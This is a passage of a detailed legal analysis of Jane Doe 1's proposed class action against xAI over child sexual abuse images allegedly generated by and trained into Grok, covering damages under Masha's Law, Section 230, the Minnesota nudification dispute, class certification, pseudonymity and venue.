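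When a criminal statute remains seriously ambiguous, American courts read it in the defendant's favour, and they apply the same reading in civil suits so that the statute has one meaning. A judge who was unsure whether parameters contain a picture would therefore have reason to side with xAI on that point. Jane Doe 1's claim is much safer if she can find the files.

### How much could she recover?

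The closest precedent on injury is *Doe v. Boland*, a 2012 decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Dean Boland, a lawyer and expert witness, took innocent stock photographs of two girls and altered them to show sexual acts. He used the altered images in court to argue that nobody could tell real abuse images from fake ones. The girls' families sued, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 for each girl.

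Boland had not put the pictures online, and the girls had not seen them. The court still found that the altered pictures had injured them, because they used real children's identities and could haunt them later. That answers xAI if it argues that a picture causes no harm until its subject comes across it. But the girls were children when Boland altered their photographs, so the case doesn't help Jane Doe 1 meet the "while a minor" requirement. It is also a Sixth Circuit decision, which doesn't bind a court in California.

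The Star's AFP story says that victims can recover "at least" $150,000 "per violation". "At least" is right in practice, because under the current text a plaintiff can recover either her actual damages or liquidated damages of $150,000, a fixed sum that replaces proof of loss. She can take the fixed sum unless she proves more. The phrase also matches the earlier wording in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Civil remedy for personal injuries* (2010), in force at the time of *Boland*, which set a victim's damages at "no less than $150,000".

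"Per violation" has much less support. The statute sets the sum for each person who sues, not for each image or crime. The award in *Boland* was one sum per girl. In the Ninth Circuit's *A. B. v. Kowalczyk* (2026), three victims of a man with nine convictions for sexually exploiting children sought $150,000 each. That decision isn't precedent, and the request doesn't prove what the victims could have recovered, but it suggests that lawyers in this field understand the sum as one per victim.

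For a class of 1,000 people, one award each would total $150 million. If the law instead allowed one award per violation and each person proved ten violations, the total would be $1.5 billion. Both sums assume that every member was an identifiable victim of a knowing crime and overcame the problem about age.

The Center's estimate of 23,338 images of apparent children isn't a count of illegal images, and several of the images may have shown the same child. Multiplying the estimate by $150,000, which gives about $3.5 billion, would therefore be a mistake.

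The court may add punitive damages under either provision, to punish and deter. The statutes set no amount, but the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. A successful plaintiff under Masha's Law also recovers her reasonable legal fees, which could be very large in a case that needs experts to search AI training data.

Without the fixed sum, Jane Doe 1 would have to separate the harm xAI caused from the harm of the original abuse and of two decades of circulation. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in which a woman sought roughly $3.4 million in restitution from a man who had possessed two images of her abuse. The Court held that he owed an amount reflecting his own part in her losses, but gave no formula for calculating it. *Paroline* concerned a different statute, but xAI would surely cite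 it if the case proceeded under § 2252A(f) alone. Jane Doe 1's best reply would be that making new images, as xAI is accused of doing, plays a bigger part in her losses than one more person downloading old ones.

### Orders to stop and destroy

Jane Doe 1 also wants an order barring xAI from generating, possessing or transporting this material, Tech Times UK reports. Both provisions let a judge grant such an order. To make it permanent, she would normally have to show a real risk of further harm that money can't repair. The continued trade in her images makes that risk easier for her to show than for most plaintiffs, though xAI could argue that its newer safeguards have removed it.

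An order that only barred xAI from making CSAM would add little to the criminal law, and federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do. A more useful order might require xAI to check every uploaded picture against the hashes of the images in her series and report the results to the court. If xAI then failed to run the checks, she could ask the judge to hold it in contempt without proving again that it had knowingly committed a crime.

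Her request for destruction is straightforward for image files, since nobody has a right to keep CSAM. The timing needs care, because the same files could prove her case. A judge could have a neutral expert document the files before they are destroyed.

Gizmodo reports that Jane Doe 1 wants xAI to destroy all CSAM that Grok has generated, including any that the company could use for training. That request covers files xAI might train on later. To extend it to a model already trained on such files, she would have to persuade the judge either that the model's parameters contain the images or that giving up the model is a fair remedy for how xAI built it. The second argument would not require her to show that the parameters contain the images, but she would still have to prove that her images, or images made from them, had been in that model's training data.

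## Can xAI argue that its users, not the company, are responsible?

xAI has blamed Grok's users in public statements, in lawsuits against some of them, and in its defence to a British politician's claim. Over Grok's images, it isn't publicly known to have raised the defence that commentators most expect, Section 230. This 1996 US law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In January Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, described it as an open question whether a generative AI model creates content or only hosts it. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, suggested in March that the Tennessee teenagers' suit might test the point.

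The British case gives the best view so far of how xAI argues about responsibility in court. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing in London over sexualised images that users made of her with Grok. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that xAI denies breaching her data-protection rights, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". xAI also argues that she has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the images it left online, because reasonable viewers would recognise them as AI-generated fiction.

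Asato is an adult suing under English law, so xAI may answer Jane Doe 1 quite differently. The argument about obvious fiction would help the company little in California, because US law doesn't require an altered picture of an identifiable child to be indistinguishable from a real photograph.

xAI has also relied on the First Amendment, but against a Minnesota law and not against a victim. In the January class action over sexual deepfakes, the requests KQED describes are procedural, such as moving the case to Texas.

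### What Section 230 covers

In California's federal courts, a company has to meet three conditions to use Section 230, as Judge Forrest (2025), in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, explains:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The claim treats it as a publisher or speaker.
3. The claim concerns information from "another information content provider".

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A picture can therefore have two providers, and a company that is one of them can't use Section 230 as a defense for that picture.

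The Ninth Circuit says a company helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading example is a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people with housemates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, which allegedly led to housing discrimination. The court refused the site immunity for those answers, but granted it immunity for whatever users chose to write in a blank box.

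### Is a picture from Grok the user's content?

xAI's best argument is that Grok resembles the blank box. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, make this argument about AI advertising tools. The output depends on what the user puts in, they say, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. The statute helps xAI a little too. Its definition of a protected service includes software that can "reorganize, or translate content", so Congress evidently didn't expect such services to leave everything as they found it.

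But Grok, unlike a blank box, generates content. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls Section 230 vital and still argues that a chatbot is itself the speaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* finds that no candidate for the speaker fits neatly, since the user doesn't control the output, the developer doesn't generate the specific response and the model isn't a legal person. That problem is a fair one, but the words "in part" in Section 230 make it less important, because a court wouldn't have to name the main author of a picture if xAI's system supplied some of what made it illegal.

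The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, comes from the court in which Jane Doe 1 is suing. People who had lost money to fraudulent investment ads alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in March to dismiss the suit under Section 230, as the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) describes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Seeborg wrote that the tool needed the scammers' input to produce the wording, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he held that Section 230 did protect the company from plaintiffs who complained only that its algorithms had promoted the scammers' ads.

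*Bouck* is one trial judge's decision at an early stage, when he had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true. His colleagues don't have to follow it. In June he dismissed the case under a federal statute that bars certain state-law suits about securities, a separate ground that has nothing to do with Grok.

Lawyers' predictions have moved in the same direction as *Bouck*. In Fortune (2025), the data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as they could. By July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply it to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal. Senator Josh Hawley had tried to settle the question with a bill denying AI companies this immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it.

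xAI could make an argument against Jane Doe 1 that it couldn't make against the Tennessee teenagers. The teenagers' photographs were innocent, and the illegal content appeared only when Grok changed them. But if a user gave Grok one of Jane Doe 1's catalogued photographs, the file was already CSAM, and xAI could say that its system added nothing to the illegality. This argument is stronger if Grok changed the photograph less. Goldman suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't cover new material from a model but may still cover output that merely repeats what a user supplied.

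This creates some tension with her evidence of identity, which is strongest when most of the original photograph survives. She answers that altering the picture is itself part of the alleged crime, since the federal statute covers "adapted or modified" depictions and Grok did the adapting. That answer seems strong if Grok added a new sexual act but weak if the picture is close to a plain copy.

### *Doe v. X Corp.* and pictures that users post

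Section 230 is a much bigger obstacle to claims about pictures that users posted on X. The main precedent is the case Forrest decided on 1 August 2025, now usually called *Doe v. X Corp.* A trafficker had blackmailed two boys into making sexual images, and a video of them appeared on Twitter (now X). One boy and his mother reported it. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation, and it took them down only after the Department of Homeland Security stepped in, nine days after the first report. By then the posts had more than 150,000 views.

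The Ninth Circuit sorted the boys' claims by what each would have required Twitter to do:

| Claim | Does Section 230 bar it? |
| --- | --- |
| Possessing and distributing child pornography, under Masha's Law | Yes |
| Knowingly benefiting from sex trafficking | Yes |
| Leaving reported material up during a review | Yes |
| Search and hashtag features that helped people find it | Yes |
| Tools that made CSAM too hard to report | No |
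| Failing to report the video promptly to NCMEC | No |

The claim about Twitter's reporting tools did not treat the company as a publisher, because Twitter could have built a better reporting form without monitoring or removing anyone's posts. The claim about NCMEC didn't either, because the legal duty to report begins once a company actually knows about the material and does not require it to take anything down. Neither claim has succeeded yet, and the court left open whether California law allows the negligence claim.

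Jane Doe 1 relies on the same federal statutes as the boys' claim for possession and distribution. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in an unpublished, nonprecedential decision in 2023 and declined to reconsider it in 2025. Her lawyers can therefore argue that no binding decision bars such claims. But under the published opinions, immunity covers "any activity that can be boiled down to deciding whether to exclude material" that others post, and it is hard to see how a claim about a user's post would fall outside that immunity.

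Alleging a design defect doesn't necessarily avoid Section 230 either, since two of the boys' three design theories failed. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, sees more promise in Ashley St. Clair's claim that Grok itself is a defective product. He may be right, because her complaint is about what Grok produces. Jane Doe 1 may not be able to make the same argument, since her known claims are all federal.

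The boys asked the Supreme Court to take their case. NCMEC, Hawley, and Florida and 16 other states filed briefs, but the Court denied the petition, No. 25-949, on 18 May 2026, according to its docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026). A denial isn't a ruling on the law, but it leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in force, and that decision binds the judge in Jane Doe 1's case.

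Marsh Law Firm, which represents her, joined one of the briefs to the Supreme Court, so her lawyers know this obstacle well. That may be one reason they rely so heavily on pictures Grok generated.

If a user posted an abuse image and X ignored a takedown notice, Jane Doe 1 could fairly easily prove that X knew about the image, but Section 230 would probably still protect the company. Section 230 is a weaker defence for images that Grok made, but she has to prove that xAI knew what its software had produced.

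Her case would be strongest if Grok's own account had posted a picture that stayed up after the Canadian Centre reported it. xAI's system would have created the content, and the report would show knowledge from then on. X Corp. might still argue that xAI, as a separate legal entity, is "another" content provider. A judge could be sceptical, because xAI owns X.

### Why the exception for criminal law may not help her

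Section 230 has an exception so that it does not "impair the enforcement" of federal criminal law, and the exception names the chapter of the criminal code on the sexual exploitation of children. That chapter includes Masha's Law. Congress added a right to sue to that chapter in 1986, ten years before it passed Section 230, so Jane Doe 1 can argue that suing under the chapter is one way of enforcing it.

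Courts have mostly rejected this argument. The exception's heading is "No effect on criminal law", and judges have read "enforcement" to mean prosecution. In 2018, Congress added a separate exception for certain civil suits over sex trafficking, which it would hardly have needed if the criminal exception already covered civil suits. It didn't add one for suits under Masha's Law.

Section 230 would not protect xAI if federal prosecutors charged it with possessing or distributing CSAM, but it may defeat a civil suit in which a victim alleges the same crime.

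### Does Section 230 cover training?

No court is known to have decided this. xAI could easily satisfy the third condition, since other people made the old photographs and put them online. The parties would dispute the second, whether a claim over training treats xAI as a publisher.

Under Forrest's opinion, Section 230 protection depends on where the legal duty comes from and what the company would have to do to comply. A duty not to collect CSAM to build a product applies even to a company that publishes nothing. xAI could comply by leaving a picture out of its dataset, even if the post stayed up on X. On that view, Section 230 gives xAI no defence to the training claim.

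xAI's reply would be that it could avoid CSAM only by checking what other people had posted, and the Ninth Circuit says that a duty to monitor third-party content treats a company as a publisher. This seems to stretch the rule too far. The monitoring in those cases was for deciding what the public could see, whereas a developer checking a dataset is choosing raw material for its own use. By xAI's logic, a company could download CSAM from a stranger's website, keep it for training, and claim immunity because a stranger had posted it.

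xAI's reply is stronger if there was no separate dataset. Hosting a post means storing it, and the boys' failed claim was partly about possession. If Jane Doe 1 can show only that X's servers stored her images as users' posts, a judge may treat that as ordinary hosting. She needs evidence that xAI copied the images for training or did something else beyond storing the posts.

### What xAI wants from the users it has sued

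On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026) reports that police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and that xAI accuses him of misusing Grok to create CSAM. Stanciuc reports that the company wants unspecified damages and a permanent injunction. xAI relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, which requires users to cover losses they cause the company. Techdirt explains that xAI wants him to pay, under that clause, for the lawsuits his victims have brought against it.

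xAI sued two more users in late August. Both face criminal charges for allegedly making abuse images with Grok, and the company again wants them to bear the cost of their victims' lawsuits, the Irish Examiner reports. A charge isn't a conviction, and xAI would have to prove its claims against all three men.

These suits can't reduce what xAI might owe a victim. The indemnity is a contract between xAI and a user, and Jane Doe 1 isn't bound by it. If she won, xAI would have to pay her and then try to recover the money from a user whom nobody has publicly identified.

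Most individuals also couldn't pay. Fixed damages under Masha's Law are $150,000 for one victim before lawyers' fees, and a man in prison earns very little. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in the Grok suits and other litigation, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Temporary Restraining* (2026), a brief in the dispute over that state's law.

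The indemnity clause is also hard to use against claims like Jane Doe 1's. She can win only by proving that xAI knowingly committed a crime, and courts generally refuse to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing. The clause is more useful if xAI wins or settles, because it could then ask a user to cover its legal fees.

Some of xAI's statements in these suits could help the people suing it. In the July complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, the company accuses the user of "exposing real victims to profound and lasting harm". That would make it awkward for xAI to tell a jury that AI-generated abuse images do little harm to the people in them. Jane Doe 1's lawyers could probably use the statement as evidence, although it was about different victims.

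### The user's request and the company's picture

The case for blaming users is partly moral. Someone who asks for an abuse image of a child intends the harm, while xAI forbids such requests and reports people who make them. SpaceX also told investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over," how third parties use its AI. During the January surge, a pro-Musk account on X compared criticism of Grok to "blaming a pen for writing something bad", and Musk replied with his warning to users about consequences.

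A commercial illustrator is a closer comparison than a pen, because a pen's owner has to do the drawing. If a customer orders an illegal picture and the illustrator knowingly draws it, both are guilty. xAI can argue that an illustrator sees the picture, while nobody at the company may have seen Grok's. That argument is about what the company knew, and it would apply regardless of how culpable the user was.

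Asato says that xAI admits in its London defence that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. She says the company still presents itself as "a neutral bystander". This is an opponent's description, and the defence itself may word the point more narrowly. If she is right, it matters for the American cases, because xAI can hardly call a picture the user's own content if its software wrote some of the sexual detail into the request. Jane Doe 1's lawyers should ask for both the user's original words and the version that reached the image model.

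xAI also decides what the tool can do. In Minnesota it told the court that it would suspend features for users in the state to avoid fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. A company that can switch a feature off for a whole state has more control than a pen maker, although switching off a feature is much easier than blocking only its illegal uses.

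*Bouck* is relevant to the excuse that no human looked. Meta said that software had reviewed the fraudulent ads, and Seeborg found that answer "confounding" because Meta had chosen to rely on software. If judges took the same view of Grok, an automated warning that nobody read might count against xAI. Goldman criticises Seeborg for moving too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, and the question matters more here because a finding that xAI knew would mean it had committed a serious federal crime.

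The user's guilt may matter most in calculating damages. If Jane Doe 1 had to prove her losses, xAI would ask the court to hold whoever uploaded a photograph to Grok responsible for part of them.

### xAI's free-speech case against Minnesota

In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" identifiable people by adding realistic intimate body parts to their images. Only one legislator voted against the law. MPR News (2026) reports that a company can face a penalty of $500,000 for each violation and that people depicted can sue. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

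xAI says that the law restricts its users' freedom of speech and that its own rules already forbid nude deepfakes made without consent. Its best point is about breadth. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast, and xAI argues that it could cover shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for the company, agrees that the law isn't narrowly drawn. Minnesota answers in its brief that satire is safe because the law covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe.

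The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August that largely favoured xAI. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry. But it took no side on whether the judge should suspend the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The department's argument doesn't help xAI against Jane Doe 1, because she is suing under federal law.

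On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, but he did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited nearly three months to sue. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him as saying that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional issues complex and said he would consider them fully when he ruled on Minnesota's motion to dismiss. xAI gave notice of an appeal. The courts do not appear to have decided the appeal or the motion yet.

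### Does the First Amendment protect images of real children?

The Minnesota dispute is mostly about pictures of adults, and xAI's examples are very different from anything Jane Doe 1 describes. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography made with real children, and in 1990 it let states punish people merely for possessing it. The First Amendment therefore does not protect the original photographs of Jane Doe 1, whether they are on X, in a training dataset or in a user's upload.

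The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the same is true of altered pictures of identifiable children, but the federal appeals courts have generally upheld punishment for them. In a 2014 case, a man had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex. The Eighth Circuit thought the picture might have some constitutional protection because nobody had abused a child to make it. But it upheld his conviction because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl. Jane Doe 1's position is stronger than that girl's if Grok altered a photograph of actual abuse.

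*Ferber* was about real children, and *Free Speech Coalition* struck down a ban that also covered invented ones. Minnesota therefore goes too far when it says in its brief that *Ferber* leaves all AI-generated pornographic images of children unprotected. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children against a man who had kept them privately at home, and prosecutors appealed. xAI could use these cases only if the picture in dispute didn't recognisably show Jane Doe 1.

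A free-speech defence could also undermine xAI's position on Section 230. If Grok's pictures are the company's own speech, they aren't information from "another" provider. In 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used similar reasoning to deny TikTok immunity for its video recommendations. xAI avoids the conflict in Minnesota by stressing its users' rights. Minnesota replies that xAI has no right to sue on their behalf and isn't itself speaking when Grok makes a picture. xAI could quote that last argument in California to support the view that Grok's pictures are its users' content.

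The First Amendment is more likely to help xAI on particular points than to defeat Jane Doe 1's case. Since a 1959 case about a bookseller, the Supreme Court has been wary of punishing distributors for material they didn't know was illegal, because distributors would protect themselves by refusing to carry some lawful material too. xAI can cite that concern in asking for a strict reading of "knowingly". It could also object to a court order that stopped Grok from making any sexual picture of anyone. It would have very little basis for objecting to an order to block copies and altered versions of the photographs in her series.

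## Can the case proceed as a class action in California?

The case will probably stay in California, but a judge may well refuse to let Jane Doe 1 seek damages on behalf of a class. She would then continue with only her own claims, and other victims would have to bring their own suits.

### Where the case stands

The court first assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, according to Hetzscholdt's machine-written summary. On 30 August the docket held only initial procedural filings. The first case-management conference, where a judge and the lawyers plan the timetable, was due on 25 November. News coverage up to early December doesn't mention an answer or motion from xAI, a ruling, or whether the conference took place.

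The lack of a reported answer is unsurprising. Jane Doe 1 had 90 days, until 24 November, to serve the complaint on xAI. The company then has 21 days to respond, or 60 if it agrees to skip formal service. If her lawyers used the full 90 days, xAI's answer would be due in mid-December at the earliest and possibly in late January. Lawyers also often agree to extend these deadlines.

The conference date affects how soon Jane Doe 1's lawyers can seek evidence for the training claim. The two sides must meet to plan discovery at least 21 days before the conference, and neither can normally demand documents until they have met. If the November date held, her lawyers could have requested xAI's dataset records from early that month.

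Cousins might not keep the case. A magistrate judge can decide a civil suit only if every party consents, so the court will reassign it to a district judge if either side declines.

### Who would be in the class?

Hetzscholdt describes the proposed class as people whose childhood images Grok "altered" into child pornography. This is a paraphrase, so the word "altered" is worth checking against the complaint.

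If "altered" is right, the class leaves out survivors whose images xAI used only for training. It arguably also leaves out people whom Grok depicted from scratch using what it had learned. Most of the class may therefore not share the allegation that made the headlines, that xAI trained Grok on images of their abuse.

Her lawyers may have defined the class narrowly on purpose. Nobody can say who is in Grok's training data until someone searches it, and a court is unlikely to approve a class that nobody can describe. They could ask to widen the definition later if discovery turns up abuse images in a dataset.

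The words "child pornography" in the class definition cause a different problem. Judges dislike definitions that include only people who would win, because anyone who loses was then never a member and can sue again. This definition has that flaw only in part, since a member could still lose by failing to prove that xAI acted knowingly. But someone would have to apply the criminal definition to each picture just to decide who belongs to the class.

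The March suit proposes a very similar class, which Lieff Cabraser (2026) described as everyone in the United States whose real childhood images Grok altered into sexualised ones that show their face and other identifiable features. "Sexualised" is broader than "child pornography", so nearly everyone in the August class would also be in the March one, including Jane Doe 1 if Grok altered her photographs as she alleges. According to Lieff Cabraser, the July version of the March suit covers people whose childhood images "were used through xAI's Grok" to make sexually explicit content. "Used" is broader than "altered" and might include a picture that Grok made from its training.

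Two sets of lawyers are therefore asking to represent many of the same people. A judge can choose one set to lead before deciding whether to approve a class. If both suits went ahead separately, a class settlement in one could end class members' claims in the other.

### Applying Rule 23

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four tests for every class action:

- **Numerosity:** there are too many members for all of them to sue together in the ordinary way.
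- **Commonality:** the members share at least one question whose answer would help to resolve all their claims.
- **Typicality:** the representative's claims are typical of the members' claims.
- **Adequacy:** the representative and her lawyers will protect the other members' interests.

A class seeking damages must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones, which lawyers call predominance, and that a class action is a better way to handle the dispute than separate suits. A class seeking only a court order doesn't have to pass those two tests, but a single order has to suit the class as a whole. Jane Doe 1 would have to prove all this with evidence, because the judge doesn't assume that the complaint is true at this stage.

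Numerosity should be easy to show. Courts are usually satisfied with about 40 people, and CyberScoop reports that the suit alleges thousands. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 23,338 images from 11 days on X alone. If only 1% of those images met the legal definition and showed a real child, and each child appeared in five of them, the class would still include about 47 children.

Commonality should not be hard to show either. Class members share the questions of whether Section 230 protects pictures that Grok makes and what xAI's managers knew about its filters. The January complaint over sexual deepfakes cites a July 2025 post in which a senior Grok employee said xAI "urgently" needed people for its safety team. Grok Imagine launched eleven days later. Evidence of that kind would be the same for every member.

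I would expect a damages class to fail on predominance, mainly because of the word "knowingly". If general knowledge that Grok was making CSAM is enough, one trial could settle the point for everybody. But the trial would require thousands of inquiries into who uploaded what, whether software flagged it and whether anyone read the warning if each member has to prove that xAI knew about her picture. Judges are more likely to require that individual proof. They would also have to decide, picture by picture, whether the content was explicit enough and the child recognisable.

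The fixed sum of $150,000 under Masha's Law helps Jane Doe 1 seek a class action, since members who take it don't have to prove the size of their losses. But it also makes it harder for her to show that a class action is better than individual suits. Class actions are most useful when each claim is too small to be worth a lawyer's time, and a claim for $150,000 plus legal fees isn't. Her best reply is that many victims don't know what material Grok made depicting them and will never sue on their own. As a compromise, a judge could approve a class only for particular questions, such as how Section 230 applies, and leave the rest to individual trials.

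### Is Jane Doe 1 a typical member?

Jane Doe 1 differs from most of the people she wants to represent. Her original photographs were already CSAM, while the other known plaintiffs mostly say theirs were innocent. She was also an adult when Grok allegedly altered her photographs, but the Daily Journal describes the proposed class as possibly "thousands of minors". If the court decides that Masha's Law doesn't cover adults in her position, she would be asking to represent children on a claim she doesn't have herself.

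Her lawyers could deal with this by adding a child as a second representative or asking for a separate subclass of adults. At least one other plaintiff, Jane Doe 4 in the March suit, has the same problem. She is in her twenties, according to Michigan Public, and her stepfather allegedly gave Grok a photograph of her at about 11. If the judge in that suit rules first on whether she was a victim "while a minor", that ruling will be the best available guide to Jane Doe 1's chances.

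Her position is also unusual when it comes to what a court could order. Requiring xAI to check uploads against hash lists of known abuse images would help her most, but it would do nothing for a child in a family photograph that isn't on those lists. An order to block sexual edits of any real person's photograph would help both of them, so it is a better basis for a class, although xAI would probably object to its breadth.

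### Finding members without exposing them

In a 2017 case about cooking oil, the Ninth Circuit ruled that plaintiffs don't have to show in advance that they have a practical way to identify every class member, which removes one obstacle here. But if a judge approves a damages class, the lawyers must send individual notice to every member they can identify with reasonable effort, so that people can opt out.

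xAI's records are the obvious place to start, if the company kept them, but they may contain a child's face and no name. For victims whose images are in the catalogues, a neutral administrator could have xAI compute hashes of the pictures that people gave Grok to alter, then ask NCMEC which ones belong to known series. NCMEC or the police may already know who those children are. The lawyers would need to see only the number of people found.

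Victims in ordinary photographs are harder to find. Some will appear in criminal cases. Others could come forward and run hashing software on their own childhood photographs, then send the administrator only the resulting codes to compare with xAI's uploads. NCMEC's Take It Down service already works in much the same way for sexual images of minors. Hashing would miss anybody who no longer has the photograph that the offender used.

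Face recognition would find more people, but it would require a new database of victims' faces, and a false match could lead to a letter telling a woman that abuse images of her exist when they don't.

Even a correct notice can do harm, because a survivor who has declined the FBI's notices about her images may not want to hear about them from a class-action lawyer. One solution would be to notify people through the FBI's programme only if they have opted in, and to rely on public advertising for everyone else. The judge would have to decide whether that counts as reasonable effort.

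### Suing under a pseudonym

The administrator could keep the members' names under seal, but the lead plaintiff is at greater risk of being publicly identified. Courts normally presume that parties will use their real names, as *Doe v. TEA DATING ADVICE, INC* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, explains. Judges make exceptions in sexual exploitation cases. One reason, given in the order in *H.C v. Roblox Corporation*, is that refusing a pseudonym may deter other victims from suing.

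xAI fought this point in the January suit. *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity* quotes a filing of 15 May in which its lawyers said there was "nothing inherently stigmatizing" about revealing that someone had made a deepfake of the plaintiff, provided the picture itself stayed sealed. The argument overlooks what people do with a name. In allowing the pseudonyms on 30 July, Judge P. Casey Pitts reasoned that naming the plaintiffs could lead strangers to find and view the images, according to Internet Cases, a law blog.

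The order covers only public filings, so xAI can still learn who the plaintiffs are and question them. Pitts indicated he could make them use their full names at trial if pseudonyms risked biasing the jury. That possibility could push some of them to settle.

His order doesn't bind the judge in Jane Doe 1's case, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to her. Offenders have been trading real pictures of her abuse for about 20 years, and publishing her name would let them find out who she is now. News reports don't mention xAI challenging her pseudonym.

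### Could xAI move the case to Texas?

Until November 2024, X's terms required users to sue the company in California. Since then, they have required users to sue in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or in state courts in Tarrant County, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024). None of these courts is near X's headquarters in Bastrop, outside Austin. Eric Goldman told KQED that X was "doing a form of judge shopping".

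Judges have often enforced the clause against people with X accounts. In *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of Alabama treated it as mandatory. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California followed a November 2025 decision from the same court and sent the case to Texas after the plaintiff failed to oppose the move.

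A New York judge also ordered the transfer to Texas of a suit over nude images made with Grok, apparently the one brought by Ashley St. Clair. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that in July he refused to pause the transfer while the plaintiff asked a federal appeals court to stop it. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports that xAI had sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking its terms by filing in New York, which she called "jurisdictional bullying".

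xAI has done worse in California this year. In August Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to move a privacy suit by a Grok user, Austin Skaggs. She found that he had "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause in xAI's own terms, PPC Land reports. On 28 September Pitts declined to pause the January suit or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

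xAI's arguments before Pitts suggest what it might try next. The company said that the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen. They added that one plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions.

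The fourth plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to be an X user, and Jane Doe 1 may be in the same position. A clause about where to sue normally binds only people who agreed to the contract containing it, and a woman who never opened an account would not have agreed to it just because a stranger gave Grok her photograph. News reports don't say whether Jane Doe 1 has an account with X or Grok. If she does, xAI will probably argue that she must sue in Texas.

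Courts sometimes hold a person to a contract she isn't a party to if she relies on it in her own suit. That argument looks weak against Jane Doe 1, because she cites the companies' terms as evidence that xAI trained Grok on public posts and doesn't claim any right under them.

xAI could also ask for Texas simply because it is more convenient. That would be difficult, since both earlier complaints give the company's main address as Palo Alto, and the January complaint says the employees mainly responsible for Grok work in California.

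The clause could still cause problems for the class, because many members will have X accounts and xAI could argue that their claims belong in Texas even if Jane Doe 1's don't. If the terms also waive class actions, as many companies' terms do, xAI could try to exclude those members from the class. Children could partly counter these arguments, because minors can usually cancel contracts they have made.

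If the case moved to Texas, Ninth Circuit decisions would also no longer bind the judge. One held that each republication of child pornography may be a new injury. Another held that Section 230 protects X from claims over what users post, though the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, also reads Section 230 broadly.

### Could criminal cases hold up the suit?

xAI asked for a pause in the January suit because of the criminal proceedings related to South Carolina Roe's claim. Federal law puts an injured child's civil suit on hold during a prosecution over the same events.

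A broad reading of that law could keep a class action from ever reaching trial, because in a class of thousands, at least one member's abuser would nearly always be awaiting prosecution. It would be more sensible to pause only the affected member's claim. Pitts's refusal suggests that one prosecution won't necessarily stop everyone else's claims, but a judge might still pause Jane Doe 1's case if prosecutors charged someone with making the images of her.

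### The March suit and the Arkansas families

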